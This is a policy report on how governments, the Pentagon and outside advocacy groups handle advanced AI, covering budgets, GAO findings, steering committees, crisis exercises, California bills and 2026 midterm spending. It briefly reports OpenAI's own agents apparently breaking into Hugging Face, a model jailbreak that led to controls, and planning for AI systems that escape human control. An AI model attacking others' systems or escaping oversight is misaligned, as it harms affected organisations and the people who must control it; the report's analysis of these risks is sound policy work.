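Britain's prime minister was involved in AI testing from the start. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier models. Its chair reported directly to Sunak, and by November the taskforce had become UK AISI. Jade Leung now works at UK AISI and also advises the prime minister, so test results can reach the prime minister without passing through several departments. But an adviser who helps run the institute is badly placed to tell the prime minister that its work is poor or its budget too large.

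The European Union has no comparable leader, because the president of the European Commission shares power with 27 national governments that control their own armies and intelligence services. Negele and colleagues found European leaders poorly informed about frontier AI, so a decision that depended on them might start late even if they then agreed quickly. The EU AI Office can at least demand information from a developer without first convincing a head of government that the subject matters. In Washington in June 2026, by contrast, the president's aides could act within a day, and the testers had no formal say.

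China coordinates AI policy through the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. In 2023 the party set up another commission to direct science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and seven agencies jointly issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 August.

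Even so, the final Chinese rules were weaker than the draft. They exempted systems not offered to the public, and called for companies to improve the accuracy of their training data, whereas the draft had required them to guarantee it. Party leadership therefore didn't eliminate bargaining among ministries and companies, though it may have shortened it. Outsiders know little about who advises Xi on AI, so they can't tell whether his advisers hear from technical staff more reliably than Trump's do.

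Some decisions need the leaders of both countries involved. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A testing agency could not have agreed to this by itself. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

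Each government can share through the channel only what it knows. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were probably behind it. If the target had been Chinese, an American official using the channel in those four days could honestly have said that the United States didn't know who was responsible, but Beijing might not have believed it.

### Speed, and who gets heard

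People who favour running AI policy from the centre argue that only a leader's office can make departments act together and quickly. Leaders' offices have acted quickly, but there is weaker evidence that they make departments agree. The White House had Treasury, Commerce and its own cyber director working on one problem within a day, and Britain built a testing body in about seven months. But American officials argued about Mythos before, during and after the controls, and created a task force in October partly to settle disputes that earlier decisions had left open.

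Critics say that decisions at the centre of government depend on who has access to the leader. In May, Sacks reportedly helped delay an order by warning Trump about it. In June, a warning from the head of Amazon reached the top of the White House within a day, while CAISI's tests of the model seem to have made little difference. Amazon may well have been right, but a company with the same finding but no access to the White House might have waited much longer for an answer.

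This evidence is biased because it comes largely from officials who talked to reporters about their colleagues. Reporters favor stories about rivalries, and an aide gains nothing by leaking that a technical memo changed everybody's mind. CAISI may therefore have had more influence than the published accounts suggest. However, its head's meetings with Anthropic took place after the order, and officials' opinions of him don't affect that timing.

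It is still unknown whether the June decision was a good one, because nobody has published tests that would settle how dangerous the jailbreak was. The decision left customers without the product for 19 days. It stopped a serious threat if the jailbreak let ordinary users write working attacks, but added very little safety if other public models could do the same. The government might know which was true if it had asked its own testers to examine the jailbreak first, even for a day.

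The White House may not keep responsibility for AI for long. The Force's charter allows it to hand its functions to an agency, and Kupor has said that AI regulation could end up divided among several. Moving this work to agencies would free some of the president's time, but it would also bring back the disputes between departments that led the White House to take over AI policy, unless one agency had the authority to settle them.

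## How military organisations plan for advanced AI

The Pentagon is far larger than any civilian agency that might take over AI policy from the White House, and part of its job is planning for wars that may never happen. One might therefore expect it to be good at preparing for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. But military planning for AI covers three different tasks:

- adopting today's AI, such as software that finds targets in drone video
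- planning for rivals' AI, for instance by working out what China's forces could do with better models
- preparing for AI that makes existing war plans obsolete, or that escapes human control

Officials often conflate these tasks. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained the phrase "AI-first" to senators, he said AI would help American forces respond faster than any adversary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. His explanation covers the first task and part of the second. A military could do both well and still have no plan for an AI system that nobody controls.

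### Where the money and staff go

The Pentagon doesn't publish its AI spending by task, but public evidence suggests that most of it goes to adopting today's AI. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems such as drones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports 378 uses of AI across the department. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. Before GenAI.mil, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI at all, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

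No visible effort on that scale addresses AI that might escape control. The main body Congress has created to study such AI is a committee of senior officials who all have other jobs, and the section of law that set up the committee provides no money. Work on rivals' AI is harder for outsiders to judge because intelligence agencies do much of it in secret.

The Pentagon can't say exactly how many AI staff it has because it hasn't finished identifying its AI workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended a timeline for doing so, and in 2024 the Pentagon answered that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more funding. The recommendation was still open in May 2026.

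### The budget cycle

New US military programmes normally get their money through a cycle now called planning, programming, budgeting and execution, which Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the early 1960s. The table shows roughly how it works for fiscal 2029.

| Step | Approximate dates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Pentagon leaders and the Joint Staff compare threats with existing forces, and the secretary issues guidance on priorities |
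| Programming | Early to mid-2027 | Each service and agency proposes its programmes for the next five years |
| Budget review | Mid-2027 to December 2027 | Cost analysts and the comptroller check the proposals, and the deputy secretary settles disputes |
| Request | February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress |
| Legislation | February to September 2028 | Congress authorises programmes in one law and provides money in another |
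| Execution | From 1 October 2028 | The Pentagon spends the money |

These dates often slip. If Congress hasn't passed the spending law by October, it usually extends the previous year's funding, and the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes until the full law passes.

Suppose a planner realises in December 2026 that the Pentagon needs a 50-person unit to deal with AI agents that have escaped control. The services drew up their fiscal 2028 proposals months earlier, so unless someone senior forces a late change, the unit has to wait for fiscal 2029 and gets its first money in October 2028, 22 months later. If AI capabilities double every four months, they will have grown by a factor of about 45 by then.

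The Pentagon can also acquire new technology outside the regular budget cycle. It can move money between programmes, but congressional committees must approve large transfers. Congress can pass an extra spending law, as it often does for wars. Special contracts for prototypes let the Pentagon skip many of the usual purchasing rules, and in July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies.

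These routes can be very fast once a senior leader wants something. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. Little happened for two years. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, Congress provided extra money, and by the end of 2008 the military had received more than 10,000 of them. By the time Gates acted, roadside bombs had been killing American soldiers for years, and the purpose of the vehicles was obvious.

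The fast routes work best for things the Pentagon can buy, such as vehicles, drones and software subscriptions. A military can pay for a war game or a contingency plan from existing funds, so the budget cycle doesn't explain why it lacks one. Both need time from experienced planners and from officers senior enough to act on the results.

### Why militaries take up some innovations and not others

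According to the adoption-capacity theory that the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it.

The cost of adopting a new military technology depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilians also buy the technology, since their purchases help pay for its development. Horowitz judges whether a military can change by how much it spends on experiments, how narrowly it defines its main job, and how old it is. Older organisations tend to have more people whose careers depend on the existing way of fighting. Long-established groups such as ETA, the Basque separatists, never adopted suicide bombing, for example, even though it is cheap.

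Navies needed both money and organisational change to use aircraft carriers well. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But the Royal Navy mostly expected carriers to scout for and support its battleships, and the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades. The United States and Japan learned to launch large attacks from several carriers at once, which required admirals willing to treat the battleship as secondary and new training for pilots and deck crews. At Midway in June 1942, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. After the war, navies knew what carriers could do, but few could afford a fleet of them and even fewer could run one well.

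Horowitz's theory fits the Pentagon's experience with AI fairly well. GenAI.mil spread quickly because companies had already paid to develop the models, and because an officer can use a chatbot without changing jobs. AI for combat is harder to adopt. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that combat AI needs clean data, clear lines of authority and older systems that can work with it, and that most programmes stall over these requirements. The same article argues that a lead of a few months over Chinese models matters little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

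Preparing for AI outside human control would require the most change, since this is no military branch's main job and no officer's promotion depends on it. However, the theory mainly explains how an innovation spreads after someone has proved it works. Nobody has yet fought a war with transformative AI, so the theory can't predict which military would adopt it best.

### The January 2026 strategy and the AI office

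On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. According to The Cipher Brief, the strategy holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. It set a goal of giving staff new commercial models within 30 days of public release. GAO notes that it also called for models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses.

The Cipher Brief says that "the budget did not follow" but gives no figures. The budget cycle may be part of the reason, because the services had already drawn up their fiscal 2027 proposals by January 2026. A strategy signed that month could shape regular spending only from October 2027, and any earlier spending had to come from existing money or one of the faster funding routes.

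The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted models led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a commander doesn't want a supplier deciding during an operation which lawful uses to allow. But if an AI system escaped control, the military would need immediate help from the company that built it, and the dispute makes that harder to arrange with a leading developer.

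The office responsible for carrying out the strategy, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has also moved. When the Pentagon created it in December 2021, it reported to the deputy secretary so that its chief would be "empowered", according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon put it under the head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is now also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Some analysts warned that this would sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let it work much more quickly.

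Both could be right. A research and engineering department is well suited to getting products to troops quickly, but less obviously suited to telling the army and navy to rewrite their war plans.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes, contracts and partnerships continue under the new name, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while AI researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the office has started preparing for AI that capable.

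### What GAO found

GAO's October study looked at how the Pentagon carries out its policy on "responsible AI", which covers testing and monitoring AI systems and holding people accountable for them. The policy mostly concerns AI the Pentagon already uses, but a military will need the same skills to handle more dangerous systems later.

In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 tasks for carrying out its AI policy, and 29 were still incomplete by April 2026. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the work, including an AI ethicist. Military Times reports that only three were filled as of February 2026, and that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was restructuring.

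The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that it had no plan to review the effects. Seven vacancies are a tiny part of that, but the AI office was trying to recruit specialists while Hegseth was personally approving exceptions to a hiring freeze.

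A working council that was supposed to coordinate responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the military said they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 64 pieces of responsible AI work, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting how often it must meet, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the meetings could stop again.

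GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Air Force said companies disclosed too little about the data and design of their proprietary models. The Marine Corps said it could not use the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools on classified networks.

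Ten projects out of 378 can't show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the ten projects had at least begun to apply the principles, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. The findings about staff and the council are more reliable because they come from the office's own officials, who had no reason to exaggerate them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the vacancies.

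### The committee on future AI

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon (Rounds (2025)). Congress put a version of the bill into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 and renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in that act, many meant to speed up adoption. Section 1535, which creates the committee, is the main one about systems more advanced than any that exist.

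The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what rivals may do with it, and assess whether humans could still override AI in military systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, gives its deadlines:

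| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The defence secretary must have set up the committee |
| Every three months | It must meet at least once |
| 31 January 2027 | The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress and publish the unclassified part |
| 31 December 2027 | The committee's legal basis expires |

A committee set up on time should have met at least twice by December 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the committee exists or has met. The committee may have met privately, since the law requires only the report to be published, but outsiders cannot check this before the end of January.

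The committee's members could get things done if they agreed. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members are the second-ranking officers of the services and the officials in charge of purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget. They are also among the busiest people in the Pentagon, so most of the analysis will depend on how many staff they assign to it, which the law doesn't specify.

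The dates also fit badly with the budget cycle. The report is due a few days before the president normally sends Congress the fiscal 2028 budget, which is too late to change it much. Its recommendations could still influence planning for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. Unless Congress extends the committee, it will have ended nine months before then.

Some members of Congress want a more permanent effort. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon's AI office. The initiative would run war games, write plans for working with AI developers in an emergency, and within a year help to update the military's contingency plans. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate training in AI or equivalent experience. If the AI office struggles to fill ten posts, it would probably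 also struggle to staff the initiative, which adds about a dozen duties. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the same year's defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon.

### Exercises for a crisis

Much of the public thinking about AGI and war has come from research institutes. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe five problems AGI could pose for governments. It might give one country a decisive new weapon, or shift the balance of power more gradually, for example through economic growth. It might help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own against human wishes. Countries might also become more likely to fight while AGI was still being developed, because each feared what the other would do with it.

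The remedies for these problems can conflict. If the United States raced to build AGI before China, it might avoid facing a decisive Chinese weapon, but it would have less time to make sure its own system stayed under control.

RAND has also run crisis exercises, called Infinite Potential, in which current and former officials play the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, AI agents of unknown origin attack American computer systems. The players' decisions depended heavily on who they thought was responsible, because a foreign government, a terrorist group and an uncontrolled AI system call for different responses. Threatening retaliation, for example, may deter a government but would not deter software that nobody is directing. RAND concluded that the United States needs to be able to analyse such an attack quickly and to have plans and contacts ready beforehand.

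An exercise is weak evidence of how a real government would perform, because its designers choose the problem and officials who agree to take part may know more about AI than those who would be on duty. But finding out who was responsible has since proved difficult in a real incident. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, even though it had their records. A military command without those records might take much longer.

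The exercises the military itself has publicised are closer to its current work. In April 2026, the Army brought companies to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise that examined how to use AI to defend computer networks, as well as gaps in policy (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). Such defences would help against an attack by AI agents, though the purpose of the exercise was to speed up the adoption of AI.

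Even proposals about AGI tend to focus on rivals. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, includes loss of control among five ways that AGI could change the balance of power, but the exercise it recommends is about when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI. Mark Beall, in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, calls the competition with China "the race we understand". Planners have decades of intelligence on China and a known list of its ships and missiles, but no such record for an AI system that escapes control.

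### What took the planners' time

The war with Iran began too late to explain the lack of preparation. The council on responsible AI had resumed meeting six months before the war began, and the seven posts were already empty in the month it started. Most of the time available for the 64 pieces of work had also passed by then.

Officials said the council lapsed because the people who should have organised its meetings were writing guidance on generative AI and helping with advice on AI risks for the whole government. This work was useful, but it left the team of three little time for anything else. The reorganisation of the AI office then gave its managers a reason not to hire. The first task, adopting today's AI, therefore took more effort away from making it safe than any war did.

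The war may have delayed the steering committee, which would explain the silence about it, but there is no direct evidence of this. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April, a few days before the ceasefire, when several of its members would have been helping to run the war. Fighting had resumed by June, around the time the committee should have held its first meeting.

### Whether militaries plan better than civilians

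Defenders of military planning can point out that few civilian agencies prepare so seriously for events that probably won't happen. Armed forces keep contingency plans for wars nobody expects, and officers spend years in staff colleges and exercises. The US Navy started planning for a war with Japan in the early 1900s and practised it in repeated games at its war college. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that everything in the war except the kamikaze attacks had come up in those games. He was exaggerating, since the attack on Pearl Harbor had surprised the fleet, but the navy had thought through a long campaign across the Pacific before it had to fight one.

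Senator Richard Blumenthal, a critic of the Pentagon, said in September 2026 that it can be very effective at assessing risks but had avoided doing so for AI, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian news report by Népszava that cites Politico.

On the public record, the US military has done no better than civilian agencies. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI stopped meeting for much of a year, as Britain's pandemic readiness board did, and both left long lists of unfinished work. Britain's lapse is easier to explain, because it had moved its planners to another emergency, while the Pentagon had not diverted its people to a war.

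The public record leaves out classified plans, a bigger gap for the military than for most agencies. The Pentagon may have a detailed secret plan for AI that escapes control, and GAO's study would not have found it because it examined a different policy. Harrigan's amendment suggests that at least one member of Congress thought the military had not adequately updated its war plans for AGI, though he may not have seen the most secret ones.

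The navy's success against Japan is also better evidence for planning against rivals than for planning against AI without an owner. Japan had a capital, a fleet and a government that could surrender. An escaped AI system might be running on commercial computers inside the United States, where civilian agencies usually lead and the law limits what the armed forces can do. Military planners would first have to agree with the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the company involved on who was in charge. This is mostly a coordination problem, and GAO found that coordination was the Pentagon's weak point even among its own departments.

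A good plan can also be forgotten. In 1999 the US military command for the Middle East ran an exercise called Desert Crossing, about what would happen if Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq fell. The exercise indicated that the country might break apart even with 400,000 troops there. General Anthony Zinni, who led the command at the time, later said that he called his old headquarters before the 2003 invasion to ask about the exercise, and nobody there had heard of it.

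## How small outside communities influence AI policy

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the retired general Anthony Zinni had to remind US Central Command about Desert Crossing, a war game it had run in 1999 to plan for Iraq after Saddam Hussein. Governments depend on outsiders even more for knowledge about AI, because most governments never had that knowledge.

An outside community is a network of researchers, funders, advocates or investors who share beliefs about AI and hold no public office. Agencies and legislators with few specialists get ideas, people, test results and draft laws from these communities. Some of the communities can afford more staff than the agencies. GovAI, a London group that studies AI policy, spent $11.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), while Congress gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million.

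Outside groups can influence policy without changing anyone's mind. A Senate aide may already want AI companies to report accidents but have no time to write the bill. An advocacy group that gives her a competent draft saves her weeks of work. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called such help a "legislative subsidy" in 2006. It mostly goes to officials who already agree, so a community can shape its allies' proposals without persuading its opponents.

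### Epistemic communities and advocacy coalitions

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and roughly what governments should do. His best-known case is a pollution control plan that Mediterranean countries adopted in the 1970s, although some of them were hostile to each other. Haas credited much of the plan's success to a network of marine scientists and ecologists. Governments that gave these experts posts or advisory roles, such as Egypt's and Algeria's, became stronger supporters of the plan. He thought leaders turn to such networks mainly when they are unsure what is going on.

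Paul Sabatier, who proposed the advocacy coalition framework in 1988, expected experts to disagree. In his framework, a coalition can include legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups who share basic beliefs and work together for a decade or more, usually against at least one rival coalition. Members will change their minds about details, such as how quickly a company should report an accident, but rarely about fundamentals, such as whether the state should restrain an industry at all. Big policy changes therefore tend to need an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster.

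Sabatier's framework fits AI better. Marine scientists could settle an argument by sampling the water, but AI researchers have no agreed way to test whether a future system would escape human control, and their forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades.

At least three communities compete to influence AI policy. AI safety groups worry most about catastrophes from future systems. Many of their members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Civil-rights and labour groups worry more about discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, often from systems already in use. Investors and companies are divided. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants light regulation, while Anthropic wants more.

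### Framing the problem

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

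Few phrases can be traced so directly from an advocacy group to a leader. But the speech doesn't show that the statement changed European law, because legislators were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models.

Civil-rights researchers had an earlier success in October 2022, when the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that drew on years of their work on discriminatory software. The blueprint was not binding, but President Biden's executive order on AI a year later had sections on civil rights and workers as well as on dangerous models. Investors and companies more often describe AI as a race with China, and President Trump acted on that argument.

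### Placing staff

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for people with technical knowledge to work in government for a year or two. Politico reported in October 2023 that its fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House and Senate committees that handle much of AI policy. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute. The fellows answer to the offices that host them, so their placement shows only that they had an opportunity to influence policy.

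Companies have paid for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and in 2023 it used money from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to place a small group of AI specialists in Senate offices.

GovAI trains people for jobs in AI governance. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and it accepted 81 by one count in its report and 74 by another. It says about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in the field a year later. Recent participants went to UK AISI, the US Senate, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI has also lent staff to the British department responsible for AI. Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, worked at GovAI early in her career.

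Annual reports are written partly for donors, who like to read that alumni got influential jobs. Some of those alumni would have gotten such jobs anyway, since anyone chosen over more than 200 other applicants probably had good prospects already.

Investors placed fewer people, but in more senior positions. Trump began his second term with two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as his main AI advisers. The Associated Press notes that their experience was in investing rather than in evaluating models. Both had left their advisory jobs by November 2026. Unlike a fellow drafting memos in a Senate office, Sacks could warn the president directly, as he reportedly did over the order on model reviews.

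### Paying for research

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET researcher Saif Khan wrote papers on how the United States and its allies could restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. He then joined the White House staff, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed controls broadly like those in his papers.

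Security officials had their own reasons for wanting those controls, so the controls might have come about without CSET. But like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, CSET had prepared in advance, working out which machines mattered and which countries made them. The grant paid for people to study an obscure supply chain full-time when few others were doing so. Funders can influence policy in this way by choosing which questions to pay for, without telling researchers what to conclude.

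Other communities also have funders. In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI, with an emphasis on rights, democracy and workers.

### Advising on official texts

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Politico reported that December that staff at RAND had helped to draft the order, and RAND confirmed that they had been involved. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological risks. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director and had worked in Biden's White House.

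RAND staff's work on the text itself is better evidence of influence than a fellow's job title. RAND said that its purpose is to advise policymakers, and Matheny told his staff that security agencies had asked for its analysis. Neither statement rules out influence, because a government that asks for help with a subject it barely understands gives whoever answers a good deal of influence.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also regulates models by how much computing went into them, and it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

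Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair for the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most dangerous models. GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, so the same small organisation was helping to write the rules and helping companies meet them. There may have been few other people who understood both sides.

### The Bletchley summit and UK AISI

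Outsiders helped create Britain's AI testing body and then joined it. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning about a race to build "God-like AI". In May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June his government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce that became UK AISI. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to give up stakes that conflicted with the job. He recruited academic researchers, and the taskforce's early partners included the testing group that became METR.

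In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

Outsiders supplied most of the expertise, but Sunak had his own reasons to take up AI. He wanted Britain to have a role in the world after Brexit, and ChatGPT had made AI a subject that other leaders would travel to discuss. In Kingdon's terms, Hogarth and his colleagues had a proposal ready when a politician wanted one.

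More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, signed an open letter just before the summit. They complained that the summit was closed, dominated by big technology companies, and focused on speculative dangers while employers were already using software to hire and dismiss people. The letter had little effect on the guest list or on the work of the new institute, which mainly concerned severe risks from advanced models.

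### Sponsoring bills in California

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and an outside group that proposes the bill and lobbies for it is officially its sponsor. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, a youth group called Encode Justice, and an economic justice organisation. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to prepare safety plans and keep a way to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm.

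SB 1047 split the usual coalitions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, AI safety groups and Elon Musk supported it. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size rather than by how risky their uses were.

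Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group studying how to regulate frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended public safety disclosures, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect these recommendations, without SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its liability for catastrophes. Encode and the economic justice organisation sponsored this bill too. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September.

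The sponsors of SB 1047 eventually got a law, but their opponents did much to shape its contents. Neither side changed its mind about regulation in general, but they could agree on disclosure, which is roughly how Sabatier expected coalitions to learn from each other.

Labour groups did worse that autumn. California's union federation sponsored SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after he signed SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 affected only a handful of companies, while SB 7 would have affected employers across the state.

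### Election spending in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. A super PAC can raise unlimited money but can't give it to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mostly buys advertising.

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. It has one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile by the technology industry critic Molly White. Leading the Future (2026) reported in its official filing that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the total at $75.5 million by the end of March. All but about half a million dollars came from four people: Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving,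 belongs to the AI safety community, but anyone can check these figures against the filings.

The Public First network, which supports stricter oversight, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of that to Anthropic, whereas Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) mentioned $20 million from the company in July. The network's parent organisation doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily resolve the discrepancy.

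NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for both networks after the election, and Citation Needed counts what each reported spending on advertising for or against federal candidates:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate advertising in federal filings | $37.3 million | $24.7 million |
| Total spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
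| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The totals are higher than the amounts in the filings partly because they can include spending the filings leave out, such as money for general advertising about AI and for state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

The win rates, 85% and 59%, are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 will win even if its money has no effect. Backing a likely winner may still help a group get a meeting later, but it doesn't guarantee the winner's vote. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

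Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, was the clearest target. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a June Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First spent $15 million for him, and a group founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores lost, although his supporters had spent about twice as much as his opponents. The industry's money may have helped to defeat him, but WYSU (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law without attracting similar attacks.

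The attack was probably meant as a warning to other legislators, but it also seems to have motivated the other side. Public First raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at such spending. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected.

Both networks mostly avoided the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Money may have more effect in primaries because fewer people vote in them, but by autumn candidates also might not have wanted the industry's support. Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in South Carolina, which Trump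 had won by 18 points.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, so the next House will have two members who have already written AI laws. But Leading the Future needs less from Congress than Public First does, because under the filibuster, a group that wants to stop a bill usually only has to keep 41 senators from supporting it.

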